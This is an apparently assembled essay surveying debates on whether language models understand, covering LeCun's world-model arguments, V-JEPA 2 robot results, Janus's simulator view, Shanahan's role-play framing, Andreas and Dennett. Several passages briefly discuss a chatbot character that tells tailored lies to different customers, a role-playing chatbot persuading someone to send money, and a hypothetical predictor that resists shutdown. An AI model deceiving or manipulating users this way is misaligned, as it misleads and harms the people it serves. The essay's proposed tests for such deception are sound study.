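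Browning and LeCun thought language models had some understanding, but that it was shallow, like that of a student who repeats a professor's jargon. The systems of the time could explain how to do long division without being able to do it. Browning and LeCun traced the problem to language, which is good at naming objects, properties and relations but poor at conveying an irregular shape, the working of a complicated mechanism or the movements needed to surf a wave. People can communicate through language because they share a lot of unspoken knowledge. Someone who hears "the box was in the pen" can tell that the pen is a playpen because they know how big boxes and pens are. Browning and LeCun concluded that a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence, however long it trains.

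They wrote that language models had the attention span and memory of roughly a paragraph, which was true in 2022 but is now out of date. Their point about surfing has held up better, although a learner might piece together from many descriptions what no single one conveys, as the octopus in Michael's essay did with colour words.

### What LeCun means by a world model

LeCun thinks language models lack a world model, by which he means a model that predicts the state of the world at time t + 1 from its state at time t and an action that an agent imagines taking. He distinguishes this from a model that only predicts what will happen if nobody intervenes. Astronomers can predict where Mars will be next year, but they can't affect it, so their model doesn't have to cover the effects of actions.

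In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) suggests that common sense is a collection of world models, which an agent uses to judge what is likely, plausible or impossible. A self-driving system may need thousands of trials to learn that taking a bend too fast is dangerous, but a teenager already knows enough about how objects move to predict that the car will skid. The teenager can therefore learn to drive in about 20 hours without crashing repeatedly.

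Others use the term "world model" more loosely. In *From language models to world models*, an article for the French data protection authority, Chatellier (2026) notes that the definition is still disputed and lists video-game simulators and 3D scene generators among the systems called world models. A language model that kept track of the pieces on a chessboard would have a world model in one common sense. LeCun would also ask whether it could predict the results of its own moves and use those predictions to choose among them.

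### The data argument

LeCun often compares language models with a four-year-old child. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, put the training text of a large model at 10^13 tokens of about 2 bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through it. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun counts 2 million fibres in the optic nerves, each carrying about 10 bytes a second, so the child has received

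16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 × 10 ≈ 1.15 × 10^15 bytes.

That is more than fifty times as much as the model. At this rate, the child overtakes the model after 300 hours.

By late 2025 the gap had closed. In a debate with Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, LeCun spoke of models trained on 30 trillion words and put both the model's data and the child's at roughly 10^14 bytes, according to The Decoder's *The case against predicting tokens to build AGI*. The amount of text had grown about fivefold since the lecture, but the figure for the child had also shrunk about tenfold. Spread over 16,000 hours, 10^14 bytes is a little under 2 million bytes a second, and the lecture had assumed 20 million. (The Decoder still gives the rate as 20 megabytes a second, which would put the total back at 10^15.)

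LeCun draws the same conclusion from both sets of numbers. IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* quotes him as saying "we're never going to get to human-level intelligence by just training on text". But his argument has changed. In his 2024 figures the child had more data than the model, which could explain the child's advantage. If they have the same amount, the advantage must come from what is in the data or from how the child learns.

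Raw bytes are a poor measure of how much can be learned from sight or text. By the lecture's figures, a child who stares at a white wall for an hour receives 72 billion bytes, as much data as 270,000 books of 100,000 words each. Most of what the eye receives repeats what it received a moment earlier. Text is far denser, because people mostly write down what they think is worth saying. One sentence about how a disease spreads can summarize years of observation.

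In a talk summarised in digifella's *Yann LeCun’s Argument* (2026), LeCun responds to the point about repetition by saying that redundancy helps a system that learns by prediction. He is right, because a system can learn to predict a hidden part of a scene only if that part depends on the parts it can see. It could learn nothing from pure noise, which has no redundancy. But if redundancy is what makes data useful, LeCun can no longer rely on the byte count. We need to know how much regularity a learner can find in video or text, and which facts about the world that regularity concerns, and we can't find out either by multiplying nerve fibres by seconds.

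The argument is harder to apply to blind children, who grow up to be as intelligent as anyone else without receiving 10^14 bytes through the optic nerve. LeCun says that they get their data through touch. That may be so, but he would need to estimate how much data touch provides for the comparison with text to mean anything.

Adam Brown raised a different objection in the debate, which 林 reports in *楊立昆再潑LLM冷水*. He used AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, to argue that a system can learn slowly from its data and still end up better than people. This counters the idea that inefficient learners must stay below human level, but it doesn't help where data are scarce. AlphaGo could play as many games against itself as its training required, whereas a robot learning to wash glasses can't get its data by breaking millions of them.

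### The error-growth argument

The 2024 lecture also argued that language models are "doomed" by writing one token after another. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and nothing the model writes later can bring it back. An answer of n tokens is correct only if the model avoids this at every token, so

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n.

With e = 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens is correct with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37. For 1,000 tokens, the probability is about one in 23,000. LeCun said the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign.

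The algebra is right, but e is probably not the same for every token. After "The capital of Australia is Canb", a model is very unlikely to get the rest of the word wrong. Most tokens in an answer are like this, and the risk is concentrated in the few places where several continuations are plausible. If only one token in a hundred carries the 1% risk, a 1,000-token answer has ten risky places and is right about 90% of the time.

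The assumption that errors are permanent is a bigger problem. LeCun pictures a tree of all possible token sequences with a smaller tree of correct answers inside it. A token leaves the smaller tree only if no continuation could end in a correct answer. Suppose a model writes that 17 × 6 is 112, checks the sum, and corrects it to 102. The wrong sum didn't take it out of the smaller tree, so it doesn't count towards e. The formula still holds, but e is now the rate of mistakes that the model never repairs, and nobody has shown that this rate is anywhere near 1%.

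Checking can make a long answer much more likely to be right. The 1,000-token answer, with a 1% risk of error at every token, can be divided into ten passages of 100 tokens, each with a 37% chance of being right. If the system can tell whether a passage is right, and rewrites a wrong one until it has made ten attempts, the chance that all ten attempts fail is 0.63^10, or about 1%. All ten passages then come out right about 90% of the time, compared with one time in 23,000 without the checks, and the system writes at most ten times as much text.

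This calculation assumes a perfect checker. Mathematical proofs and computer programs come closest to allowing one, since software can verify the proof or run the program. A model that invents a date in a biography may fail to detect the error when it rereads the sentence, and if it bases later sentences on the date, the error can spread much as LeCun describes. So his worry is still reasonable for long answers that neither the model nor anything else can check.

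By 2026 LeCun accepted part of this reply. He told Manyika that a system can check its own output when the output is a program or a proof. He also described systems that produce many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best, calling them "no longer pure LLMs" (large language models) and their way of searching "very primitive". If these systems are not pure LLMs, the formula applies to systems that companies no longer rely on for their hardest problems.

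LeCun made a related complaint in his lecture: a language model performs a fixed number of computational steps for each token, whether the question is easy or hard. This is also less of a limit when the model writes out its working, because a thousand tokens of working take a thousand runs of the model, and each run can use the output of earlier runs.

### The planning argument

LeCun's argument about planning is stronger. His 2022 paper describes how a machine could plan with a world model. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and an "actor" module proposes a sequence of actions. The world model predicts the resulting states, and a cost module scores how bad they would be for the agent's goals. The actor adjusts the sequence to lower the cost, carries out the first action, observes the result and plans again. Control engineers have used much the same method since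 the 1950s and call it model-predictive control.

Long plans also need to be made at several levels of detail. In the 2024 lecture, LeCun gives the example of a trip from his office in New York to Paris. At the top level, the plan is to get to the airport and catch a plane. Getting to the airport then becomes the goal at the level below, where the plan is to go down to the street and take a taxi. Nobody plans the whole trip as a sequence of muscle movements. LeCun's design includes a module that would break tasks up this way, but he calls the module the most mysterious part of the proposal and leaves open how a machine could learn to do this.

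He thinks language models have nothing equivalent. They produce an answer token by token without searching for the best one, so developers have to prepare them in training for the situations they will meet. Training always misses some rare questions, and on those a system that seemed brilliant "suddenly looks totally stupid".

In April 2026 he extended this criticism to AI agents, which are systems that act through tools. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that almost none of them can predict the outcome of their actions, and that this might make them dangerous.

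The weak part of LeCun's argument is the factual claim that agents can't predict the results of their actions. A coding agent may write that removing a function will make three tests fail, then remove it and find that those three tests fail. It has predicted the result of an action in words. LeCun says that search should happen in an abstract space rather than in language. That may well be better, but it doesn't show that agents working in language can't predict anything. Experiments are needed to find out how well they predict, and in which domains.

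Agents can also act well without predicting much. In *Beyond LLMs*, jerlich explains that a "model-free" system, which learns the right response to each situation directly, can still have a rich representation of the world. Such a system would probably do worse in new situations. A software agent can often compensate by trying something, checking the result and undoing it. The planning argument is strongest for machines that can't undo their mistakes, such as a robot that drops a glass.

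### Predicting representations instead of pixels

LeCun thinks that training the same kind of model on video won't meet his objection. He had worked on predicting video for at least ten years before language models took off. A language model can assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary because the vocabulary is finite, but there is no such list of possible next frames. Someone filming a street can predict that a bus will keep moving, but not how each leaf on each tree will flutter, and a model that has to predict every pixel has to deal with the leaves too. According to his 2022 paper, early models that tried this on simple videos produced blurry predictions.

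LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns the visible part of a video into a list of numbers, called a representation, and a second encoder does the same for the hidden part. A predictor then estimates the second representation from the first, and training reduces the difference between the two. Because the system doesn't have to reproduce the pixels, the encoders can leave out unpredictable details. LeCun compares this to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without describing the positions of its molecules.

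If such a system's encoders gave the same numbers for every video, the predictor would always be right, but the system would have learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. The version described below guards against it by making the second encoder a slowly updated average of the first, instead of training it directly.

This is a limited argument against language models. LeCun himself says that predicting every detail is "not too much of a problem" for language. A language model also builds representations as it computes its output, and it may also drop details that don't help it predict. So the case for JEPA applies mainly to data from cameras and other sensors, and one could accept all of it and still think that text prediction works very well for text.

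### V-JEPA 2 and the robot arm

Assran, Bardes and colleagues, including LeCun, tested the idea on robots in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). They trained an encoder with about a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video, by hiding parts of each clip and having the system predict the representations of the hidden parts. Then they froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm and records of its gripper's movements. The predictor learned to predict the representation of the next frame from a representation of the scene and a movement, which makes it a world model in LeCun's sense. The team called it V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned".

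The researchers gave the robot a photograph of the result they wanted. The system tried out hundreds of possible movements in its predictor, made one whose predicted result was closest to the representation of the photograph, and then planned again. Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, running each task ten times in each. They compared it with Octo, a model that learned to imitate recorded robot movements.

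| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

With twenty trials per task, the exact percentages don't mean much. The system did better at picking up a cup and placing it than at just grasping one, which is probably chance or a difference in set-up. But its advantage over Octo is too large and consistent to dismiss.

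The researchers also ran the tasks in one laboratory with Cosmos, a model that predicts video by generating it. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement and never managed to pick up an object and place it. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds, and succeeded with the cup 80% of the time and with the box 50% of the time. This supports LeCun's view that a robot is better off not predicting every pixel, although the two systems also differed in size and training data. (They tied at grasping the box, at 20%.)

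The researchers gave the robot a lot of help. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied two extra photographs of intermediate stages, so the system did not have to work out that it must grasp the cup before moving it. To plan a trip to Paris, a system would have to work out such steps itself. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked.

Assran and colleagues also report that the system's predictions get less accurate the further ahead they go, because each prediction builds on the one before. LeCun called the same kind of problem fatal for language models. The robot in Assran's study copes with it by observing the scene again after every movement. An agent built on a language model can do much the same by running its code and reading the error message, so it is hard to see why accumulating errors should be fatal to one design and not the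 other.

### LeCun and the mathematics of 2026

LeCun left Meta in November 2025, according to Antena 3's *„Este un dezastru”*. Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry everything it knows* (2026) reports that he found it politically difficult to stay because Meta's new superintelligence team was interested only in language models. He founded AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence) in Paris, and by April 2026 the company had raised more than $1 billion to develop world models.

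LeCun's 2024 Harvard lecture listed "reasoning, planning, math" among the things language models are not good for. By coincidence, one of its slides showed a prompt asking Meta's image generator for a Harvard mathematician proving the Riemann hypothesis with the help of an intelligent robot. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's model Claude.

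When Elon Musk said that superintelligence had arrived, LeCun replied that it was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence", as NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports. He pointed out that no car could yet drive itself everywhere, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, and that no robot came close to what an eight-year-old can do without training.

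People replied that self-driving cars better than human drivers were already carrying passengers, and that the 17-year-old had really had 17 years of training. LeCun could accept the second point, since his theory is that people spend those years building a world model. But it makes "20 hours" a misleading measure of how fast people learn.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, drew the opposite conclusion from the proof. Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* reports his view that a lack of raw intelligence no longer holds AI back in other fields, and that models had needed context, specialised knowledge and know-how there. "Know-how" is also Browning and LeCun's word for much of what language leaves out. Wang treats it as something to add to models that are already intelligent enough, while LeCun thinks it makes up most of intelligence.

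LeCun's reply to Musk is a fair objection to the word "superintelligence", if that means being better than people at everything. It doesn't address his own earlier claim about mathematics, which was wrong. He could say that mathematics is the best case for a language model, because it consists of symbols and a computer can check each step. That fits his view that the physical world is the hard part. It is much harder to reconcile with the 2022 essay, which held that language models have a shallow understanding of *everything*, because a student who only repeats the professor's jargon would not help to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

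He could also say that the systems doing this mathematics are no longer pure language models, since they have had post-training and may search and check their work. But if his claim is only about pure language models, it is no longer a criticism of what the companies are building. When he said in the April lecture that it was "complete BS" to expect language models to reach human-level intelligence, he was talking about an industry that has hundreds of billions of dollars invested and is betting on language models with post-training, search and tools. If his claim covers those systems too, the results in mathematics count against it, and his best remaining evidence is that robots still struggle to pick up a box.

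## Janus and Shanahan: the model as a simulator of characters

Bender and LeCun both ask how much *the model* understands. In *Simulators*, a September 2022 essay on the online forum LessWrong, Janus argues that people who ask this often confuse a language model with the characters in the text it produces. If GPT-3 writes an argument between a priest and an atheist, each character may have clear beliefs, but it would be odd to ask which of them GPT-3 agrees with.

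Janus was writing about base models of the GPT-3 generation. ChatGPT came out almost three months later, and most people have since used only assistants, which keep much the same manner from one conversation to the next. GPT-3 had no consistent manner and, depending on how the text began, might write like a physicist or a teenager on a message board, or produce a table of share prices.

### Agents, oracles, genies and tools

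Before GPT-3, people who worried about advanced AI mostly imagined a few types of system. An agent acts to achieve a goal, an oracle gives true answers to questions, a genie carries out commands and a tool does one job. Janus argues that a base model is none of these, although the right prompt can make it behave like any of them.

Janus argues against treating a language model as an agent whose goal is to predict text. Such an agent should steer conversations towards clichés, because they are easy to predict, and try to stop people from switching it off. Pretraining encourages neither behaviour. The model predicts the next token of text that already exists, so its predictions never affect what comes next, and training never rewards it for influencing anything.

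A base model is a poor oracle because pretraining rewards likely text, whether or not it is true. Janus mentions a user who got a correct answer by telling the system to simulate a very intelligent version of itself. That instruction would not have helped an oracle that was already giving its best answer.

A base model is a poor genie because it continues a command as text instead of carrying it out, as GPT-3 did with the request about the Moon landing. Unlike a route planner, it has no particular task, since the same parameters can continue a legal letter or a chess game.

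Janus also considers calling the model a role-player, but thinks this suggests someone behind the mask who likes playing roles, and sees no evidence of one.

### The simulator and the simulacra

Janus calls the model a "simulator". A simulation imitates how something develops over time, in this case a text. Each new token moves the text one step forward, and the model is the rule that determines which steps are likely. The characters and processes that appear in the text are called simulacra. A simulacrum can be a person, but it can also be a thunderstorm in a story or a computer printing error messages.

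Janus compares the model to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a student who passes a chemistry exam and one who fails it, so the second student's failure is not evidence of a flaw in the laws. On this account, "Does GPT-3 know the boiling point of ethanol?" is a poor question, because with the same parameters a simulated chemist may give the right figure and a simulated six-year-old may not. A failed test is evidence about the character that one prompt produced, and a different prompt might produce a character who passes.

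The comparison between a language model and the laws of physics is imperfect. A real chemist's knowledge is in the chemist's head, but a simulated chemist can reliably give a boiling point only if the model's parameters encode it or the prompt supplies it. So the model holds a great deal of specific information that the laws of physics don't. Janus accepts that laws and the things they govern play different roles in physics and in language models.

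Another difference is that physical laws act on a complete state of the world, while a page of text leaves almost everything out. If a detective in a story has not opened a drawer, there may be no fact about what is inside. The model supplies the contents when the text needs them. Janus calls such simulations "lazily rendered", a phrase from computer graphics, where a program can save work by drawing only what it needs.

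Janus draws from this picture what they call the prediction orthogonality thesis. The older orthogonality thesis holds that an agent can combine any level of intelligence with any goal. Janus's version holds that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents pursuing any goal, with any degree of skill up to the limit of its own ability. A model that can continue a grandmaster's chess game can also continue a beginner's, and it has to produce blunders to do so accurately. It can also write one speech for a ban on hunting and another against it without favouring either side.

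Janus states that the thesis depends on the assumption that training has produced something that only predicts. Models are trained on how well they predict, and a system with goals of its own might predict just as well. The thesis describes what a pure predictor could do, but we need other evidence to show that a particular model is one.

### One text, two possible authors

An example shows how a character can emerge from next-token prediction. Suppose a text begins: "When a ship sails away, its hull disappears before its mast. The reason is". The author could be A, who teaches astronomy, or B, who thinks the Earth is flat. Given the information available to the model, the author is A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2.

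Author A would write "perspective" next with probability 0.05, because the usual explanation is the curvature of the Earth. Author B would write it with probability 0.5. The best prediction is an average of the two, weighted by how likely each author is:

P(perspective) = 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14.

Suppose the system draws "perspective" from its distribution. The word is now part of the text, and it counts as evidence about the author. B accounts for 0.10 of the 0.14, so

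P(B, given "perspective") = 0.10 / 0.14 ≈ 0.71.

The text continues: "Go and look for yourself." Say that A would write this sentence here with probability 0.01 and B with probability 0.04. The second update is

P(B) = (0.71 × 0.04) / (0.71 × 0.04 + 0.29 × 0.01) ≈ 0.91.

The change in weights affects everything that follows. Suppose the next words are "The Earth is", and A would continue with "flat" 1% of the time and B 70% of the time.

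| Text so far | Weight of A | Weight of B | Probability of "flat" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening only | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| After "perspective" | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| After "Go and look for yourself." | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.64 |

The system wrote as someone who thinks the Earth is flat, though nobody had told it to. It drew a word that had a 14% chance and continued in a way that fitted the word. If it had drawn "curvature" instead, which A would write far more often than B, it would probably have continued as the astronomy teacher.

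Pretraining pushes a model towards this behaviour because the average penalty is lowest when the predicted probabilities match how often each token follows. If the training text came from a mixture of authors, the ideal predictor gives the weighted average. A real model only approximates this, and it need not keep a list of the countless possible authors or carry out these sums as separate steps.

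### Role play and twenty questions

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) applied Janus's idea to chatbots. They describe how a developer can turn a base model into a chatbot. The developer writes a short introduction to a helpful assistant, like the opening of a play, and adds some sample dialogue. Software puts this text before the user's message, and the model continues with what the assistant would probably say, which they call role play.

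Shanahan and colleagues think the comparison with an actor is slightly inaccurate, because an actor in a scripted play studies one part in advance. They see a chatbot of this kind as more like a performer in improvised theatre. At any point, many characters fit what it has said so far, and they describe these characters as being in "superposition", meaning a probability distribution over them. In the ship example, authors A and B are in superposition, and their weights shift as the text grows.

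They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person asks the chatbot to think of an object without naming it, then tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. A human player would pick something, perhaps a kettle, and answer accordingly. The chatbot just produces answers consistent with its earlier ones. Suppose it has said that the object is not alive, is smaller than a car and belongs in a kitchen. A kettle, a whisk and a toaster all still fit.

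The person gives up and asks what the object was, and the chatbot names a kettle. If the person then regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a toaster instead. Every earlier answer fits both objects. Shanahan and colleagues argue that this could not happen if the chatbot had thought of an object at the start. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which presents a version of the game as a web application for students, compares it to the physicist John Archibald Wheeler's "surprise version", in which the other players secretly agree not to choose a word, and the word takes shape only through the questions and answers.

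If the object changes, the chatbot had not settled on one, but an unchanged object is harder to interpret. The chatbot might have settled on it early, or the questions might have left only one likely candidate. One could separate these cases by asking for the object right after the chatbot claims to have chosen one, then regenerating that reply many times.

The result also depends on how people set up the system. Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot could write the name of an object in a hidden monologue before the game began. It would then have a record to consult. Systems that write out hidden working can do this, so the example applies to models that have nowhere to keep their choice, and not necessarily to every chatbot.

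### Talking about what a chatbot "knows"

It is clumsy to describe a chatbot without words like "knows" and "thinks", but these words make it sound more like a person than it is. Shanahan and colleagues propose applying them to the character the model plays, without taking them literally. We can say that the assistant knows the capital of France in the way that we say Hamlet knows who killed his father. Shanahan later described this as a way to use human terms "with a degree of impunity", in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024).

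Their best example is a chatbot whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup and that cannot look anything up. If someone asks who the champions are, it names France, who won in 2018. A person who said this would be making an honest mistake. Shanahan and colleagues deny that the chatbot literally believes its answer, and say it is playing a well-informed person from before the 2022 final.

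They also explain how to distinguish three kinds of false statement by experiment. If the chatbot is making something up, regenerating its answer many times should produce a wide range of answers. If it is playing an honest character but has the wrong information, the answers should stay much the same. A deceptive character might also be consistent, but would have to tell different lies to different people. They imagine a dishonest car dealer with two customers. One knows a car's mileage but not its age, and the other knows its age but not its mileage. The dealer would lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage. A tester could play both customers and compare the replies.

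This is useful because a researcher can run these tests without first deciding whether machines have beliefs. But role play doesn't guarantee safety. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a chatbot that is only playing a part could still persuade someone to send real money to a real bank account.

They are less willing to attribute beliefs, preferences or goals to the simulator than to its characters. They say the simulator has none of its own, "not even simulated versions". Users who get a chatbot to issue threats have only brought out another character, not the model's true personality, because the model doesn't have one.

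### What good imitation requires

The parrot view and the simulator view both give reasons not to mistake fluent text for the sincere words of a single speaker, but they explain very differently how a model produces that text. Bender and colleagues described a system that stitches forms together without any model of the world or of anyone's state of mind. In the ship example, however, the model can give "perspective" the right probability only if it has learned something about what flat-Earth believers think. To continue an argument well, it has to keep track of what each person knows, wants and has already conceded. If a model works this way, it imitates people by modelling their thoughts, so the fact that it imitates is no reason to deny that it understands anything.

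Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that language models sometimes infer approximate representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations then affect the text the models produce. He demonstrated the idea with an artificial encyclopedia written by three types of author. Type A believed one set of statements, type B believed another, and type O believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each of the 10,000 articles listed ten statements by a single author, with no label for the author's type.

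Andreas trained a small neural network to predict this text. Of the articles it then wrote, 31% were consistent with a type A author, 33% with type B and 36% only with type O, so it had learned to keep each article consistent with one author's beliefs. A probe of its activity at the fifth token identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. When he set the network's starting state to the average for type A articles, it wrote type A statements 89% of the time.

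Andreas's experiment is good evidence that text can reveal what its writers believe. The network had only the text, and it recovered the hidden fact that explained which statements went together. But it would presumably have done just as well if Andreas had replaced every statement with a nonsense word, because it never needed to connect "elephants are not small" to an elephant. So Bender could accept the result and still say that the network had learned nothing about what the statements mean.

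Andreas gave a larger model, a version of GPT-3, a story in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the story described Pat as a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expects them to fall at the same rate. When the story said Pat had never seen the demonstration before, the model wrote that Pat expects the bowling ball to land first, and added that this is incorrect. The second continuation separates the character's false belief from the facts. One example proves little about how reliably a model can do this, and in another of Andreas's examples the same model contradicts itself within a few sentences. A narrator who never ate grilled cheese before their mother died goes on to say that she always made it for them.

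He also reports an experiment by Stephanie Lin and colleagues with questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of a model's answers were true. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. The prompts contained no information about the test questions. This fits Janus's complaint about treating a model as an oracle, since the model could give more true answers than it gave with the ordinary prompt.

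### Does "simulation" mean more than "prediction"?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, objects to calling GPTs imitators. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he points out that predicting what someone will write can be much harder than writing it. A person can choose the primes 89 and 97, multiply them and write "8,633, 89, 97". To predict what follows "8,633", a model has to find the factors. With large enough primes, multiplying them is still easy, but finding them from their product is practically impossible.

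The same applies to mistakes. Yudkowsky imagines an actress who knows someone well enough to predict their mistakes. She can play that person perfectly, mistakes included, without being prone to those mistakes herself. So a model trained to predict people doesn't have to think as they do, and its abilities may exceed theirs. Janus agrees that they may, and wrote that the best performance in the training data doesn't limit what a model can learn.

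The main dispute is about what happens inside the model. Critics of the essay consider it very unlikely that a language model simulating a doctor has a copy of the doctor's mind at work inside it. The word "simulates" may suggest such a copy, because a typical weather simulation represents the state of the air and calculates how it changes from one moment to the next. But even a human actor playing a doctor does more than imagine being one, and may look up the medicine, work out what the scene needs and then put the result into the doctor's words.

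Defenders of the essay reply that it makes no claim about the model's internal workings. On this reading, the simulation is the text developing one token at a time, and the model is the rule by which it develops. This avoids Yudkowsky's objection but makes the claim much weaker, because almost any program that predicts a sequence step by step would then be a simulator, whether or not it represents anybody's beliefs. Showing that a model does represent them requires evidence like Andreas's probe and intervention.

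The word is still useful for correcting the mistake of treating what one character says as the model's opinion. Janus later described most of the essay's claims as obvious to people who had used these models a lot, which seems fair.

"Predictor" can mislead people too, if they take it to mean that the model does nothing else. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls this "a confusion of levels". It argues that a person predicts the next piece of sensory data on the same level that an AI predicts tokens, and that nobody concludes from this that people don't think.

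### Which character is present?

After the second update in the ship example, B's weight is 0.91. The most accurate answer is the distribution itself, rather than a definite claim that the text has a flat-Earth author or that it has none. A researcher can estimate the distribution by generating the continuation a hundred times and counting how many defend a flat Earth. In fiction, too, there may be no fact about what a character had for breakfast if the novelist never mentioned it, but a model, unlike a novel, assigns a probability to every possible breakfast.

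It is harder to say what counts as *one* character. The example assumed two authors, A and B, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The predictions would be the same if the text were equally likely to come from A or from a third author, C, who tosses a weighted coin before starting to decide whether to write as A (60% probability) or as B (40%). A's share would still be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, and B's would still be 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. We could not determine which description is right from any amount of the model's text.

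C is obviously a strange sort of author, but our good reasons for preferring the simpler description come from our ideas about what people are like, not from the model's output. Shanahan and colleagues avoid the problem by offering a vocabulary and taking no position on whether a model explicitly represents its characters. Anyone who claims that a particular character is really there has to look for it inside the model or explain why a useful description is enough.

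### Can a simulated belief be a belief?

Searle remarked that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched, and asked why anyone would expect a simulation of understanding to understand. But some simulations do produce the real thing: a simulated pocket calculator really adds numbers, and a simulated chess player makes real chess moves. Calling a belief "simulated" therefore doesn't settle whether it is real. That depends on whether belief is more like rain or addition, which is close to the question of whether functionalism is true.

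Andreas argues that beliefs exist only for the individual agents, or characters, that a model represents in a particular text. The model as a whole is trained on the writing of people who disagree, so he sees no reason to expect it to believe or disbelieve a given statement. Shanahan and colleagues are more cautious and say that a character can appear to have beliefs. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, go further than either and defend the view that characters have minds.

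An actor who plays a flat-Earth believer is pretending, because the actor has other beliefs about the Earth and will act on them after the show. Shanahan and colleagues say that a base model has no beliefs behind the role. If so, nobody is pretending in the ordinary sense, and they can't call the character's belief fake on the grounds that the performer knows better. They need another reason to call it fake, and their own account of honest mistakes makes one harder to find. The chatbot that names France as world champion gives a stable answer that depends on what it learned, much as a misinformed person would.

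One possible reason is that the character's beliefs are too easily replaced. If the flat-Earth text continues with "The captain laughed at him and said", the model will carry on as the captain, who may well know that the Earth is round. People don't switch beliefs when someone else starts to speak. This is a better argument against ascribing beliefs to the model than against ascribing them to the character, since the flat-Earth believer hasn't changed his mind.

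The simulator view may also apply mainly to base models. Shanahan and colleagues say that the line between simulator and character may start to blur after post-training. There is also some evidence that a post-trained model can play a character while still representing the facts internally. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) found that prompting such a model to speak as a historical figure changed its statements but barely changed its internal representation of what is true.

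## The case that language models do understand and believe

Suppose a user tells an assistant that the office is closed on Thursday, and later asks it to book a meeting there for Thursday afternoon. Most people would expect the assistant to point out the problem, because it knows the office is closed and is trying to arrange a meeting that can happen. The same explanation predicts that it would book a video call for Thursday without objecting, and that it would query a delivery to the office that day. It is also true that the assistant is multiplying matrices, but nobody could use that fact to predict any of this behaviour.

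The simplest argument that models understand and believe things is that we can predict and explain what they do better in these terms than with any other description of similar length. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call people who accept at least some such descriptions inflationists, and people who reject them all deflationists. They quote Harnad's explanation of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. Harnad wrote in 1992 that if we had written to a pen-pal all our lives, we would not need to see them to infer that they had a mind. It would then be arbitrary to deny a mind to a machine that wrote just as well, simply because it was a machine. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that we should start by assuming that such a machine has a mind, and change our view if we find good evidence against it.

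### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave this way of predicting behaviour its usual name, the *intentional stance*. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes it alongside two other strategies. Someone who takes the *physical stance* predicts what a thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the *design stance* assumes that the thing will work as its maker intended, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and then predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants. A chess player does this when predicting that a computer opponent won't take the knight because it knows it would lose its rook.

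Dennett holds that a system really does have beliefs if we can reliably predict a wide range of its behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. On his view, there is no further question of whether it *truly* believes anything.

Dennett argues that we are free to take the intentional stance towards a thing or not, but whether the stance works on it is an objective fact. Belief is therefore more than a convenient fiction for people who don't know enough physics. He imagines a Martian who can predict everything we do by tracking particles. The Martian and a human overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone. From her side of the call, it is clear that someone is coming home early and bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks them to pick up some wine and drive carefully. The human predicts that within an hour a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian predicts the same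 thing, but has to calculate every turn and touch of the brakes. If it sees only particles, Dennett says, it misses a real pattern, because the car would still have arrived by any of countless other routes.

A correct prediction isn't enough to show that something has beliefs. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it won't move. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew it wouldn't move and made up the beliefs to fit.

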